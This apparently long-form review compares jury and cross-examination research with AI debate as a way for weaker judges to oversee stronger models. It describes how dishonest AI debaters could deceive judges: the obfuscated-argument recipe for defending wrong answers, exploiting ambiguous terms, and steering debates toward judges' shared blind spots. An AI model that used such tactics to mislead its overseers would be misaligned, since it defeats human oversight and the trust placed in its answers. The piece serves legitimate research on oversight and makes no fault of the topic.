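Jurors answered an average of 7.3 out of 10 factual questions correctly, with no clear difference between the groups. They evidently remembered testimony they couldn't evaluate. The experiment doesn't show that relying on credentials made them less accurate, because the biochemist's evidence was equally good in every version. Someone who can't follow a scientific argument might reasonably give more weight to the better-qualified scientist.

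### Hired guns

Some of the shortcuts jurors use count against an expert. *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments on how mock jurors respond to experts' fees. The first varied the expert's pay and credentials, and the second varied pay and how often the expert had testified before. Jurors neither liked nor believed experts who were highly paid and testified frequently. The third experiment compared complex testimony with easily understood testimony, and the effect was most likely when the testimony was complex.

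In the experiments on jailhouse informants, by contrast, an incentive to testify often made no detectable difference to verdicts. Perhaps people already have a stereotype of the expert who will say anything for money but not of the opportunistic prisoner. An expert's fee is weak evidence about whether the science is right.

Using an expert without a paying client may not solve the problem. NSF (1995), a press release from the US National Science Foundation, which funded Cooper's project, reports that court-appointed experts did not automatically influence jurors more than experts called by either side.

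### Does an opposing expert teach or only sow doubt?

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. The Court expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to expose any that got through. AI debate similarly relies on opposing debaters to expose each other's unreliable claims.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews her research on whether judges, lawyers and jurors can recognize flawed studies. Trial judges were as likely to admit a flawed study as a sound one. Among lawyers, 95% said they would try to exclude the expert's testimony, whatever the quality of the research, and they were as likely to question the validity of the good study as that of the bad ones. Jurors missed the same flaws, including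 missing control groups and confounds, which are other differences between groups that could explain a result. The difficulty therefore isn't limited to people with little education.

Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert would help jurors evaluate expert testimony. Mock jurors read the transcript of a criminal trial in which an expert testified for the defence, and the researchers varied the quality of that expert's research. The prosecution called no expert, one who gave standard opposing testimony, or one who specifically criticised the defence expert's methods. Jurors returned more guilty verdicts when they heard an opposing expert, but neither the quality of the defence expert's research nor whether the opposing expert addressed the methods made a difference. The opposing expert produced a scepticism effect, which in signal-detection terms is a change in response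 bias without an improvement in discrimination.

Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, found the same thing in three more experiments with different kinds of case. Kovera's explanation is that when jurors hear two experts disagree, they doubt that scientists generally accept the research, and so doubt both experts.

That is a sensible inference in court, where a party with a weak scientific case may struggle to find a respectable expert. It would be a mistake in a debate with assigned answers, because the debaters have to disagree whatever the truth is, and the judge learns nothing from the fact that they do.

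Jones and Kovera (2015) found an exception. In their experiment, the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the study and explain why each one undermined the conclusion, which made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research. Cross-examination sometimes has a similar effect, as *Individual versus group decision making* found when the questions exposed flaws in the weaker evidence. Criticism seems to help when jurors can follow it for themselves.

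### Arguments with an error nobody can find

A debater can show the judge a flaw only if somebody knows where it is. OpenAI researchers found this to be a serious problem when they ran debates between people in 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the short but confusing physics questions they used, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, but early debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

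Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the researchers made the format stricter. Each debater broke an argument into a few claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with just one disputed claim. Repeating this should eventually produce a dispute small enough for the judge to settle.

Debate works only if the honest debater knows which claim to dispute. Beth Barnes, playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, was confident that the water must squirt equally far from each, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

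Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, named this the obfuscated argument problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, an enormous number that is known to be composite although nobody has published its factors:

1. The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors, and shows that a reliable mathematical test identifies it as composite.
2. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and divides this into two claims: there is no prime factor below some number X, and there is none above it.
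3. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor.
4. The honest debater guesses, and the dishonest debater divides the chosen range again.

In Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes, the opponent always knew which half of the range had the wrong count. Here, if only one of the two branches at each stage contains the error, the honest debater has a 50% chance of guessing the right one. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so after ten stages the judge will almost certainly be looking at a true claim.

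The honest debater can protest that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that errors in a proof about a primality test are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. They had more trouble with physics, where, as far as they could tell, somebody could construct a wrong argument that looked like an honest one for every question they had been studying.

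A debater can follow their recipe without knowing where the error is. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the assigned answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the claim is true, uses it to support the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a claim that is true or accumulated enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend.

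Judges can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long to write out. Human experts have a milder version of this problem. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, since their confidence rests partly on experience. One of their honest physics arguments had already reached about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. If a judge were 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps, the chance that all were true would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

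### Estimating instead of locating the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest debater doesn't have to find the error. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover can then dispute the estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on a smaller claim.

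Suppose a dishonest prover presents an argument with 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. An honest estimator can give each step a 99% probability of being true. The prover can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong without knowing whether that step is the false one. If the conclusion requires all 100 steps, and the steps are treated as independent, these estimates give it a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The original trick worked because the prover couldn't locate the error, but here that inability prevents the prover from correcting the estimates.

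The same tactic could work against an honest prover. If all 100 steps are true, a dishonest estimator can still call each of them 99% likely, and the prover may find it hard to win an argument over one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need "stability assumptions", which roughly require that the answer to the main question not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. A conclusion supported by several independent lines of evidence may meet this requirement, but a long proof in which every step is essential doesn't.

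Under these assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. This improves on earlier protocols, which could force the honest side to solve an intractable problem. How much it helps depends on how many true answers have a stable argument. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out aren't encouraging, since an error in any one of many steps could undermine the whole argument.

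### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Many errors are much easier to expose than these. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong AI model (the proposer) answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged the answer. A second copy of the proposer acted as a critic and, unlike the debaters in most experiments, could decide whether to agree. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the proposer.

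The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. It scored judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for a verdict such as "incorrect" is

F1 = 2 × (times the judge gave it rightly) / (times the judge gave it + times it was the right verdict)

and macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". A judge that approves every answer gets zero for "incorrect", so it can't score well just because most answers are right.

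In the table, "checking" is the share of the judge's reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge had worked something out for itself.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
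| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't explain why the results differed. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, yet it gained as much from debate as the larger Qwen judge, which solved 65% of the programming problems.

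Where debate helped, the critic was better at classifying answers than the judge was after seeing only the answer, but in the other two pairings the critic had no meaningful advantage. The successful judges also treated the critic's objections as claims to check, whereas the unsuccessful ones tended to summarise them as testimony.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of each. In one problem, a program had to produce a tree, a branching diagram of *n* points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. The total is smallest when every other point hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has *n* points and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has one, which gives 2*n* − 1. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried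 the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and a case that would fail. With three points the total must be at least 5, but the program did not rule out 3. The judge worked through this and changed its verdict.

In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.

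In the successful pairings, judges approved a smaller share of wrong answers under debate than under consultancy, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often. Jury researchers would call this a sensitivity effect, which Levett and Kovera's opposing experts did not produce. The difference may be that an objection to code can come with a test case. Jones and Kovera's visual demonstration gave jurors something similar.

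Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals made no statistically significant difference to scores in the successful pairings, and judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For code, a second independent consultant didn't close the gap, so the benefit there didn't come simply from hearing from two models. One good objection is apparently enough if the judge can test it. Rebuttals might matter more if critics invented objections, but these critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers.

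With only five pairings, these conditions are only a plausible hypothesis. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both present in three pairings and both absent in two, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Judges in the successful pairings ended up within three points of the critic's own score, which would also happen if they had simply copied the critic. The evidence that they checked comes from their written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their verdicts.

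None of this tests obfuscated arguments, because a wrong program usually fails on some particular input, and once the critic finds that input, a much weaker judge can run the program on it.

### Debaters with no credentials to compare

Jurors who can't follow an expert turn to credentials, but two copies of one model have the same training and the same record. The PCB trial suggests that equal credentials don't force a judge back to the content. When the biochemist had strong credentials and gave complex testimony, jurors rated the two experts as about equally qualified and equally hard to follow. Even so, 91% sided with the plaintiff, and on average they put the likelihood that PCBs had caused his illness at 96%. Something else must have decided it, perhaps sympathy for a sick man or the fact that his side spoke first.

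A judge who cannot follow an expert's reasoning can still be swayed by the expert's manner. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* reports an experiment in which a video of an arrogant, disagreeable expert was less persuasive than a neutral transcript, while a video of a modest, smiling expert was no more persuasive than the transcript. The disagreeable expert with high-quality evidence was about as persuasive as the likeable expert with low-quality evidence, even though jurors had plenty of information about the quality of the evidence. A debater can sound arrogant even in a written debate.

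The weak AI judges' failures only partly resemble the jurors' reliance on credentials. Both groups failed to evaluate the content, but jurors gave more weight to the more impressive source, whereas gpt-oss-20B overruled a critic that was right. At least some of the AI judges' failures were therefore not deference. A judge that doesn't check an objection can wrongly dismiss it as easily as wrongly accept it.

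Deferring to the critic would have been a good policy in the three successful pairings, because the critic was the better classifier and had no assigned side. A critic's accuracy on problems with known answers is the closest thing an AI system has to a credential, and is probably more informative than a professor's list of publications. But in a debate with assigned answers, both copies of the model have the same record and give opposite answers, so a judge who can't evaluate the arguments has no reason to defer to one over the other.

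## Cross-examination and checking claims against evidence

A judge who can't follow an expert's reasoning may still notice when the expert gives two different answers to the same question. Trial lawyers try to draw out such contradictions through cross-examination, in which each side questions the other's witnesses. John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on the law of evidence, called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth" in a treatise first published in 1904. Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne report in *Disorder in the courtroom?* (2012) that many lawyers also believe cross-examination poses no problem for an honest witness. If both beliefs are right, cross-examination should expose liars without shaking honest witnesses.

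### Honest witnesses who change their answers

Zajac and colleagues write that cross-examining lawyers mainly aim to control the conversation, not to learn what a witness remembers. Open questions, such as asking a witness to describe everything that happened, tend to get accurate answers, but lawyers avoid them because the witness might say something that damages their case. Most of their questions therefore suggest the answer. Lawyers also jump between topics so that the witness can't see where the questions are leading.

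In 2003, Zajac and Hayne tested how cross-examination affects children's answers. They took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station and interviewed them about it six weeks later, ending with four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of the interview, and an interviewer then tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. A child who had correctly remembered trying on handcuffs might be told, "I think someone just told you to say that."

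85% of the children changed at least one answer, and a third changed all four. They were as likely to change right answers as wrong ones, so a listener could not tell from a change whether the first answer had been true. Their accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing, even among children who had originally got everything right.

Children aged 9 and 10 did better. They changed fewer answers and were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still abandoned 43% of their right answers, and their accuracy fell considerably. Some simple arithmetic shows why being better at choosing which answers to change wasn't enough. Let p be the share of answers that were right at the start. Even if the children had corrected every mistake, their accuracy would have risen only if

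1 − p > 0.43p, or p < 70%

Cross-examination of this kind can therefore improve testimony only if much of it is already wrong. In one small study that Zajac and colleagues describe, experienced trial lawyers questioned 12 young children who had earlier been through suggestive interviews. Many of the children who had formed false beliefs changed to accurate answers, though the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

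The children changed their answers under cross-examination because they went along with the questioner, not because they had forgotten what happened. O'Neill and Zajac asked some children the original, plain questions a second time instead of cross-examining them. These children also became less accurate, but cross-examination reduced accuracy several times as much. In another experiment, someone who had been on the outing but had not interviewed the children asked the plain questions again a week after the cross-examination, and accuracy returned to its earlier level.

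Adults also change their accounts under cross-examination. For *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), Valentine and Maras showed people slightly different versions of a video and let some of them discuss it in pairs, so that some picked up false details from their partners. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined everyone, trying to change each person's account on four points, and 73% of participants changed at least one. Participants changed right answers as well as wrong ones, whether or not they had discussed the video, and overall accuracy fell by about a quarter. The two groups were equally accurate afterwards, but cross-examination hadn't repaired the memories of those who had discussed the video.

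### Children coached to lie

Cross-examination looks better when the witness is lying. *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* describes an experiment with three groups of children. One group was coached to report a misdeed they hadn't seen, another was coached to deny one they had seen, and the third saw the misdeed and wasn't coached. Most of the coached children lied as instructed in the first interview. Cross-examination then got the truth out of them more effectively than repeating the plain questions did. But it also led uncoached children to take back true allegations and made children less accurate about neutral events.

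A juror who sees a child back down therefore can't tell whether the child was lying before or is giving in now. Several research groups, including Victoria Talwar and colleagues, have found that adults judge children's honesty from videos little or no better than chance. When adults judged children who had gone through both kinds of questioning, they were right 49.4% of the time after direct examination (questioning by the side that called the witness) and 52.3% of the time after cross-examination.

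Lawyers also rely on cross-examination to expose honest mistakes. According to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, this works with eyewitnesses only if the lawyer knows what makes an identification unreliable, and jurors understand why it matters and apply it to the case. Penrod and Cutler's jurors seem not to have applied it, since they remembered the conditions in which the clerk saw the robber but gave them almost no weight. Lebensfeld and Smalarz found in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (2023) that cross-examination also didn't correct for the way feedback inflates a witness's confidence.

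### Attacking the expert or the research

Debate judges spend more time weighing arguments than looking for liars, and cross-examination may be more useful for weighing arguments. *Individual versus group decision making* reports an experiment with 192 students in 32 six-person juries. They listened to a recorded trial, much like the one in Cooper and colleagues' experiment, about a man who blamed his colon cancer on PCBs at work. Each side called an expert who had tested the chemicals on rats, and the two experts reached opposite conclusions.

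One expert had a strong study, which included a control group, dosed the rats realistically, and had been published after peer review. The other expert's study had none of these features. The researchers varied which side had the strong study and gave both experts similar credentials and fees.

All the juries heard lawyers challenge both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard a lawyer question the weak expert about the flaws in his research. Jurors gave a verdict and a confidence rating on their own, deliberated for up to half an hour, and then gave both again. The researchers combined each verdict and confidence rating into a score from 1 (certain of the verdict that the weak study supported) to 22 (certain of the verdict that the strong study supported).

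| Average rating, before → after deliberation | Questions about the experts only | Questions about the research too |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of verdict (1–22) | 15.27 → 16.52 | 16.28 → 17.51 |
| Credibility of the strong expert (1–6) | 4.64 → 4.76 | 4.52 → 5.07 |
| Credibility of the weak expert (1–6) | 4.88 → 4.36 | 4.45 → 3.52 |

In the researchers' statistical model, questions about the research made individual verdicts more accurate (p = 0.002), and deliberation then improved them further. In the other juries, jurors who had said in an earlier questionnaire that they didn't enjoy hard thinking tended to become less accurate as they deliberated, though this result was borderline (p = 0.058). The raw averages are less clear, because accuracy rose by about 1.2 points during deliberation in both conditions.

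The credibility ratings are better evidence that the questions helped. Before deliberating, jurors who had heard about the flaws still rated the two experts almost equally. Afterwards they rated the strong expert 1.55 points higher, compared with 0.40 in the other juries. The strong expert gained credibility while the weak one lost it, which is a sensitivity effect. Apparently jurors had to discuss the flaws before they counted them against the weak expert.

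Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the stronger study supported. The others agreed on the wrong one or couldn't agree. Of 1,642 juror comments about the experts, 80% concerned the research and 14% peripheral information such as credentials. Surprisingly, juries with a larger share of peripheral comments were more likely to reach the right verdict (p = 0.048). In juries that had heard about the flaws, this was mainly true of comments by jurors who already favoured the stronger study. The other jurors rated these jurors as more persuasive when they made such comments. The researchers suggest that these jurors used credentials to win over people who hadn't found the science convincing.

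The two experts had similar credentials, so the comments can't have revealed who was right. They were useful because the jurors who made them were already right. The result also comes from only 32 juries. Because jurors chose what to say, juries that had already settled the scientific question may simply have had time left to talk about the experts.

The finding about individual jurors matters more for debate. If both debaters are copies of one model, a debater who attacks its opponent's general reliability also attacks its own. Objecting to a particular claim avoids this problem.

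### What exposes a lie

People usually uncover everyday lies through outside facts, such as physical evidence or what somebody else tells them. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall such lies and found that some had come out because the liar confessed.

Strategic use of evidence is an interviewing method that makes use of such outside facts. Suppose that security footage shows a man entering an office from which somebody stole a laptop. If the interviewer begins by showing him the footage, he can invent an innocent reason for the visit. An interviewer using the strategic method instead:

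1. asks him to describe his day, without mentioning the footage;
2. asks which rooms he entered and why, so that he can't easily add an excuse later;
3. shows him the footage and asks him to explain any contradiction.

An innocent visitor has little reason to hide the visit, but a thief may well leave it out. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of thieves contradict the footage, and 10% of innocent visitors do so because they forgot. With equal numbers of each, an interviewer who judged everyone who contradicted the footage to be a thief and everyone else to be innocent would be right 75% of the time. If the interviewer showed the footage first, thieves could fit their stories to it, and most of the interviewer's advantage over guessing would disappear.

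Diagnostic questioning, which Levine and colleagues have studied, can help even when the interviewer has less evidence. The interviewer asks for information that an honest person can easily give and a liar can't, preferably something that can be checked, such as who else was in the room. "Are you sure?" is a poor question by this standard because liars and honest people both say yes. People's accuracy at detecting lies can reach around 70% with interviewing methods such as the strategic use of evidence, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025).

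Surprise is harder to achieve in court, where disclosure rules often give a witness's side advance notice of the evidence. It is also hard to achieve in AI debate, because both debaters have usually read the same hidden text. A dishonest debater then knows every passage its opponent could use, though it doesn't know at the start which line of attack the opponent will choose.

### Questioning an earlier copy of a debater

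Barnes and colleagues introduced a stricter format to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions, but it exposed another problem. Debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, so they couldn't define their terms precisely, and dishonest debaters exploited the ambiguity.

For example, a dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't spill over, because the trapped air was already pushing water aside. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning the opponent wasn't attacking, and the honest debater rarely had enough space to explain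 the trick.

The solution relies on being able to restore an AI system to an earlier state:

1. A debater picks one of its opponent's earlier statements and writes a question about it, such as whether "displacement" includes the air.
2. The system restores a copy of the opponent as it was just after making that statement.
3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters, without knowing how the debate continued.
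4. The debater can repeat the question about ten times, and chooses which answer to show the judge.
5. If the copies answer consistently, the debater attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If they don't, it shows the judge the inconsistency.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

In theory, debate without cross-examination can settle problems in a class called PSPACE, which a computer can solve using a reasonable amount of memory, though it may take extremely long. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for a judge to read. A dishonest debater has to commit to every detail of such a solution because the opponent can ask a copy of that debater about any of them. The judge needs to see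 only the few details that conflict.

The closest equivalent in law is a deposition, in which a witness testifies under oath before the trial. Lawyers can quote it later if the witness's story changes, but they have to guess in advance which questions will matter. A debater can wait until the dispute is clear and then question a restored copy. This also avoids some of the problems with the child witnesses, because hours of earlier questions haven't worn the copy down and repeating a question can't suggest to it that its first answer was wrong.

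Letting a debater choose among ten answers is risky, however. If a dishonest debater contradicts itself in 20% of its answers, ten attempts will catch it at least once 89% of the time. But if an honest debater words 5% of its answers carelessly, ten attempts will still turn up at least one of those 40% of the time. Such a slip could lose the debate, because the rules tell the judge to assume that one debater never lies or misleads, so anyone caught lying should lose. A judge who saw all ten answers could better distinguish a slip from a pattern. One reader of the write-up had a similar worry that, in a version for human teams, a debater could ask something so obscure that two honest people would answer it differently.

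Barnes and colleagues were also concerned about training. The method rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies, but the opponent may be a copy too, and they thought the resulting game had no stable solution. They write that cross-examination seemed to help in practice but give no accuracy figures. Cross-examination also can't solve obfuscated arguments, because a debater that doesn't know where its error is can't reveal it under questioning.

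Human debaters can't be restored to an earlier state, so testing this with them requires a substitute. One proposal uses teams of two. A debater's partner leaves the room and later answers the disputed question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. A member of the other team then tries to distinguish the partner's answer from the debater's. If that is easy, the debater has probably changed their meaning. The researchers had not tried this version when they described it.

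### Quotations checked by software

In the debates run by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, verified quotations give the judge some of the outside evidence that people usually need to discover a lie, before the verdict instead of weeks afterwards. Jurors see exhibits, but they have no automatic check on whether a lawyer has quoted a witness correctly, so they depend on the other side to object.

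The software checks only that the words appear in the text. If a character says "I never claimed that she took the ring", a debater could quote "she took the ring" and the software would approve it. An opponent can then quote the full sentence. In a consultancy, the judge would have to ask for the context without knowing that anything was missing. Checked quotations should therefore be more reliable in a debate.

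Quotations are also better at disproving some claims than at proving them. A debater can't prove with a quotation that a story never mentions a second key, but if the story does mention one, an opponent can disprove the claim by quoting that line. If a capable opponent who has read the story doesn't quote such a line, the judge has some reason to believe the claim.

Barnes and colleagues applied the same idea to the debate itself. Debaters could label a passage and refer back to it by number, so the judge could trust that they were citing the exact words. This makes it harder for debaters to misquote each other, but it can't settle whether an argument is valid. They had tried debates about hidden texts and moved to physics partly because they wanted questions whose concepts would confuse the judge. A quotation is most useful when the dispute is about what a text says. Similarly, physical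 evidence helped Liu and colleagues' judges mainly in the one story where it was decisive.

### Questions from the judge

Jurors mostly listen in silence, though some courts let them submit written questions. Debate judges can often question the speakers directly, which should at least help them clear up misunderstandings, but asking questions doesn't seem to improve their verdicts much. Khan and colleagues found no effect on accuracy. The judges in Barnes and colleagues' early debates could question the debaters but still couldn't reliably identify the right answer.

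One likely reason is that judges don't know enough to ask the right questions. An opponent who understands the subject is more likely to know which claim is weak and to question it. Judges can usefully ask a debater to answer a question it has avoided or to explain a term. Repeated challenges meant to make a debater back down are probably less useful, since honest witnesses also back down under them.

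### When people reject an accusation

Exposing a lie doesn't help if the judge doesn't believe the accusation. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues note that people generally hesitate to accuse others of lying because false accusations have negative social consequences. In their experiment, people who had asked to see an algorithm's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw it without asking.

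Loconte and colleagues tested whether people would accept accusations from an AI lie detector. Their 373 participants each read ten short statements about events such as a car accident or an operation, half of them true. Participants also saw ratings from a fictitious AI system, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and then gave their own ratings on the same scale. The system was right 54% of the time for half the participants and 89% of the time for the rest.

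When the system called a statement a lie, participants' ratings averaged 19.4 points closer to "true" than the system's. When it called a statement true, their ratings averaged only 5.3 points closer to "lie". They moved further from accusations the system made with high confidence, which Loconte and colleagues interpret as an aversion to confident accusations.

A simpler explanation could account for much of this. Suppose that participants averaged the system's rating, a, with their own opinion, m, and gave the system a weight of w. The difference between their rating and the system's would then be

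difference = (1 − w)(m − a)

The system's ratings averaged about −25 for accusations and 25 for statements it called true. Combining these averages with the two average differences gives a w of about 0.5 and an m of about 14, which would mean that participants leaned towards belief and gave the system's opinion about as much weight as their own. Their ratings would then end up further from a confident accusation than from a hesitant one even if they trusted both equally, because −45 is further from their own opinion than −5. The same calculation gives a weight of about 0.4 for the less accurate system and 0.6 for the more accurate one.

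Participants would have done better to follow the more accurate system. Its ratings ranked a random true statement above a random lie 90% of the time, while participants' ratings did so only 76% of the time. With the less accurate system, the figures were 54% for the system and 57% for participants, a difference that may be due to chance. Participants who thought they could outperform the system tended to differ from its ratings more. Nobody had told participants how poorly people usually do at this task, and they earned nothing extra for accuracy.

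The same reluctance should do less harm in a debate with assigned answers, because the judge has to reject one of them. The judge can also accept that a claim is false without calling anyone a liar. An honest debater may therefore do better to write "according to the story, the door was locked" than "my opponent is lying about the door".

The lie detector also gave no reasons for its accusations, whereas a debater can support one with a quotation or an inconsistent answer from an earlier copy of its opponent. Setionago (2026) points out in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* that participants saw only written statements, without the conversation that would normally surround them. Judges might accept an accusation more readily if they could check it themselves, but Loconte and colleagues didn't test this.

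Judges have some reason to resist unsupported accusations when both debaters are obliged to make them. That resistance could do more harm when the critic is free to agree with an answer, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. An objection from a reliable critic is informative because the critic could have approved the answer. A judge who tended to believe answers and gave the critic's opinion only half weight could approve wrong answers that the critic had caught.

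## Several judges: voting and deliberation

Most debate experiments let one judge decide each debate, so the wrong debater can win if that judge misses something. A panel might correct such mistakes. Its members could vote separately or discuss the debate first, as jurors do.

### Counting votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how accurate a majority vote should be. Suppose that three judges each have a probability p of being right, and that one judge's mistake doesn't make the others any more likely to err. The majority is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

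P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Judges who are each right 57.6% of the time therefore reach 0.19 + 0.42 = 61% as a majority of three. The same reasoning gives the accuracy of larger panels:

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 61% | 66% | 78% |
| 53.6% | 55% | 58% | 64% |
| 45% | 43% | 39% | 31% |

Adding judges to a majority vote helps only if each is right more than half the time. If they are right less often than that, a larger panel is wrong more often. Voting does little for judges who are barely better than chance. People detect lies correctly about 54% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 people judging independently would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

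### When judges make the same mistake

Real judges read the same debate and share many habits of thought, so their mistakes tend to coincide. Suppose judges average 57.6% accuracy across two kinds of questions. On 60% of questions, each judge has an 80% chance of being right. The other 40% contain a trap, and each judge has a 24% chance of avoiding it. A majority vote of seven judges would answer about 97% of the ordinary questions correctly and 6% of those with traps. Its overall accuracy would be 60% instead of the 66% in the table, and a larger panel would do no better.

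Statisticians measure this loss by asking how many independent judges would be equally informative. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. If every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The panel is then worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Seven judges correlated at 0.5 count as 7/4 = 1.75, and no panel with that correlation can be worth more than two, however many judges join it. In the example with the traps, the correlation is about 0.31, so seven judges count as about 2.5.

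Larger groups of people can do worse for this reason. *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* reports an experiment that pooled the answers of people who had worked separately. Groups did steadily better on a test of common reasoning errors as their size rose from one to 25. But larger groups did worse, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, on logic problems that tempt people to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Larger groups improved on those problems too when the researchers used only workers who had passed a test of resisting tempting wrong answers.

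The same risk applies to a proposal called debate-by-jury. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that debaters can hack a judge by steering the debate towards the judge's blind spots. It offers juries of human judges as a partial remedy, since a blind spot that only one juror has shouldn't decide the verdict. But it warns that if jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify the error. In the example above, a dishonest debater who could turn every debate into a trap would beat a single judge 76% of the time and a jury of seven 94% of the time. A jury's average accuracy on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it would resist a debater that looks for shared weaknesses.

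### Nine AI judges, two votes

AI judges are cheap enough to use in large panels, and using models from different companies seems a natural way to reduce the mistakes they share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families on three tasks of 1,000 items each. In two of the tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the right answer.

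| Task | Worth this many independent judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Shortfall from independent voting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine models' votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the right answers.

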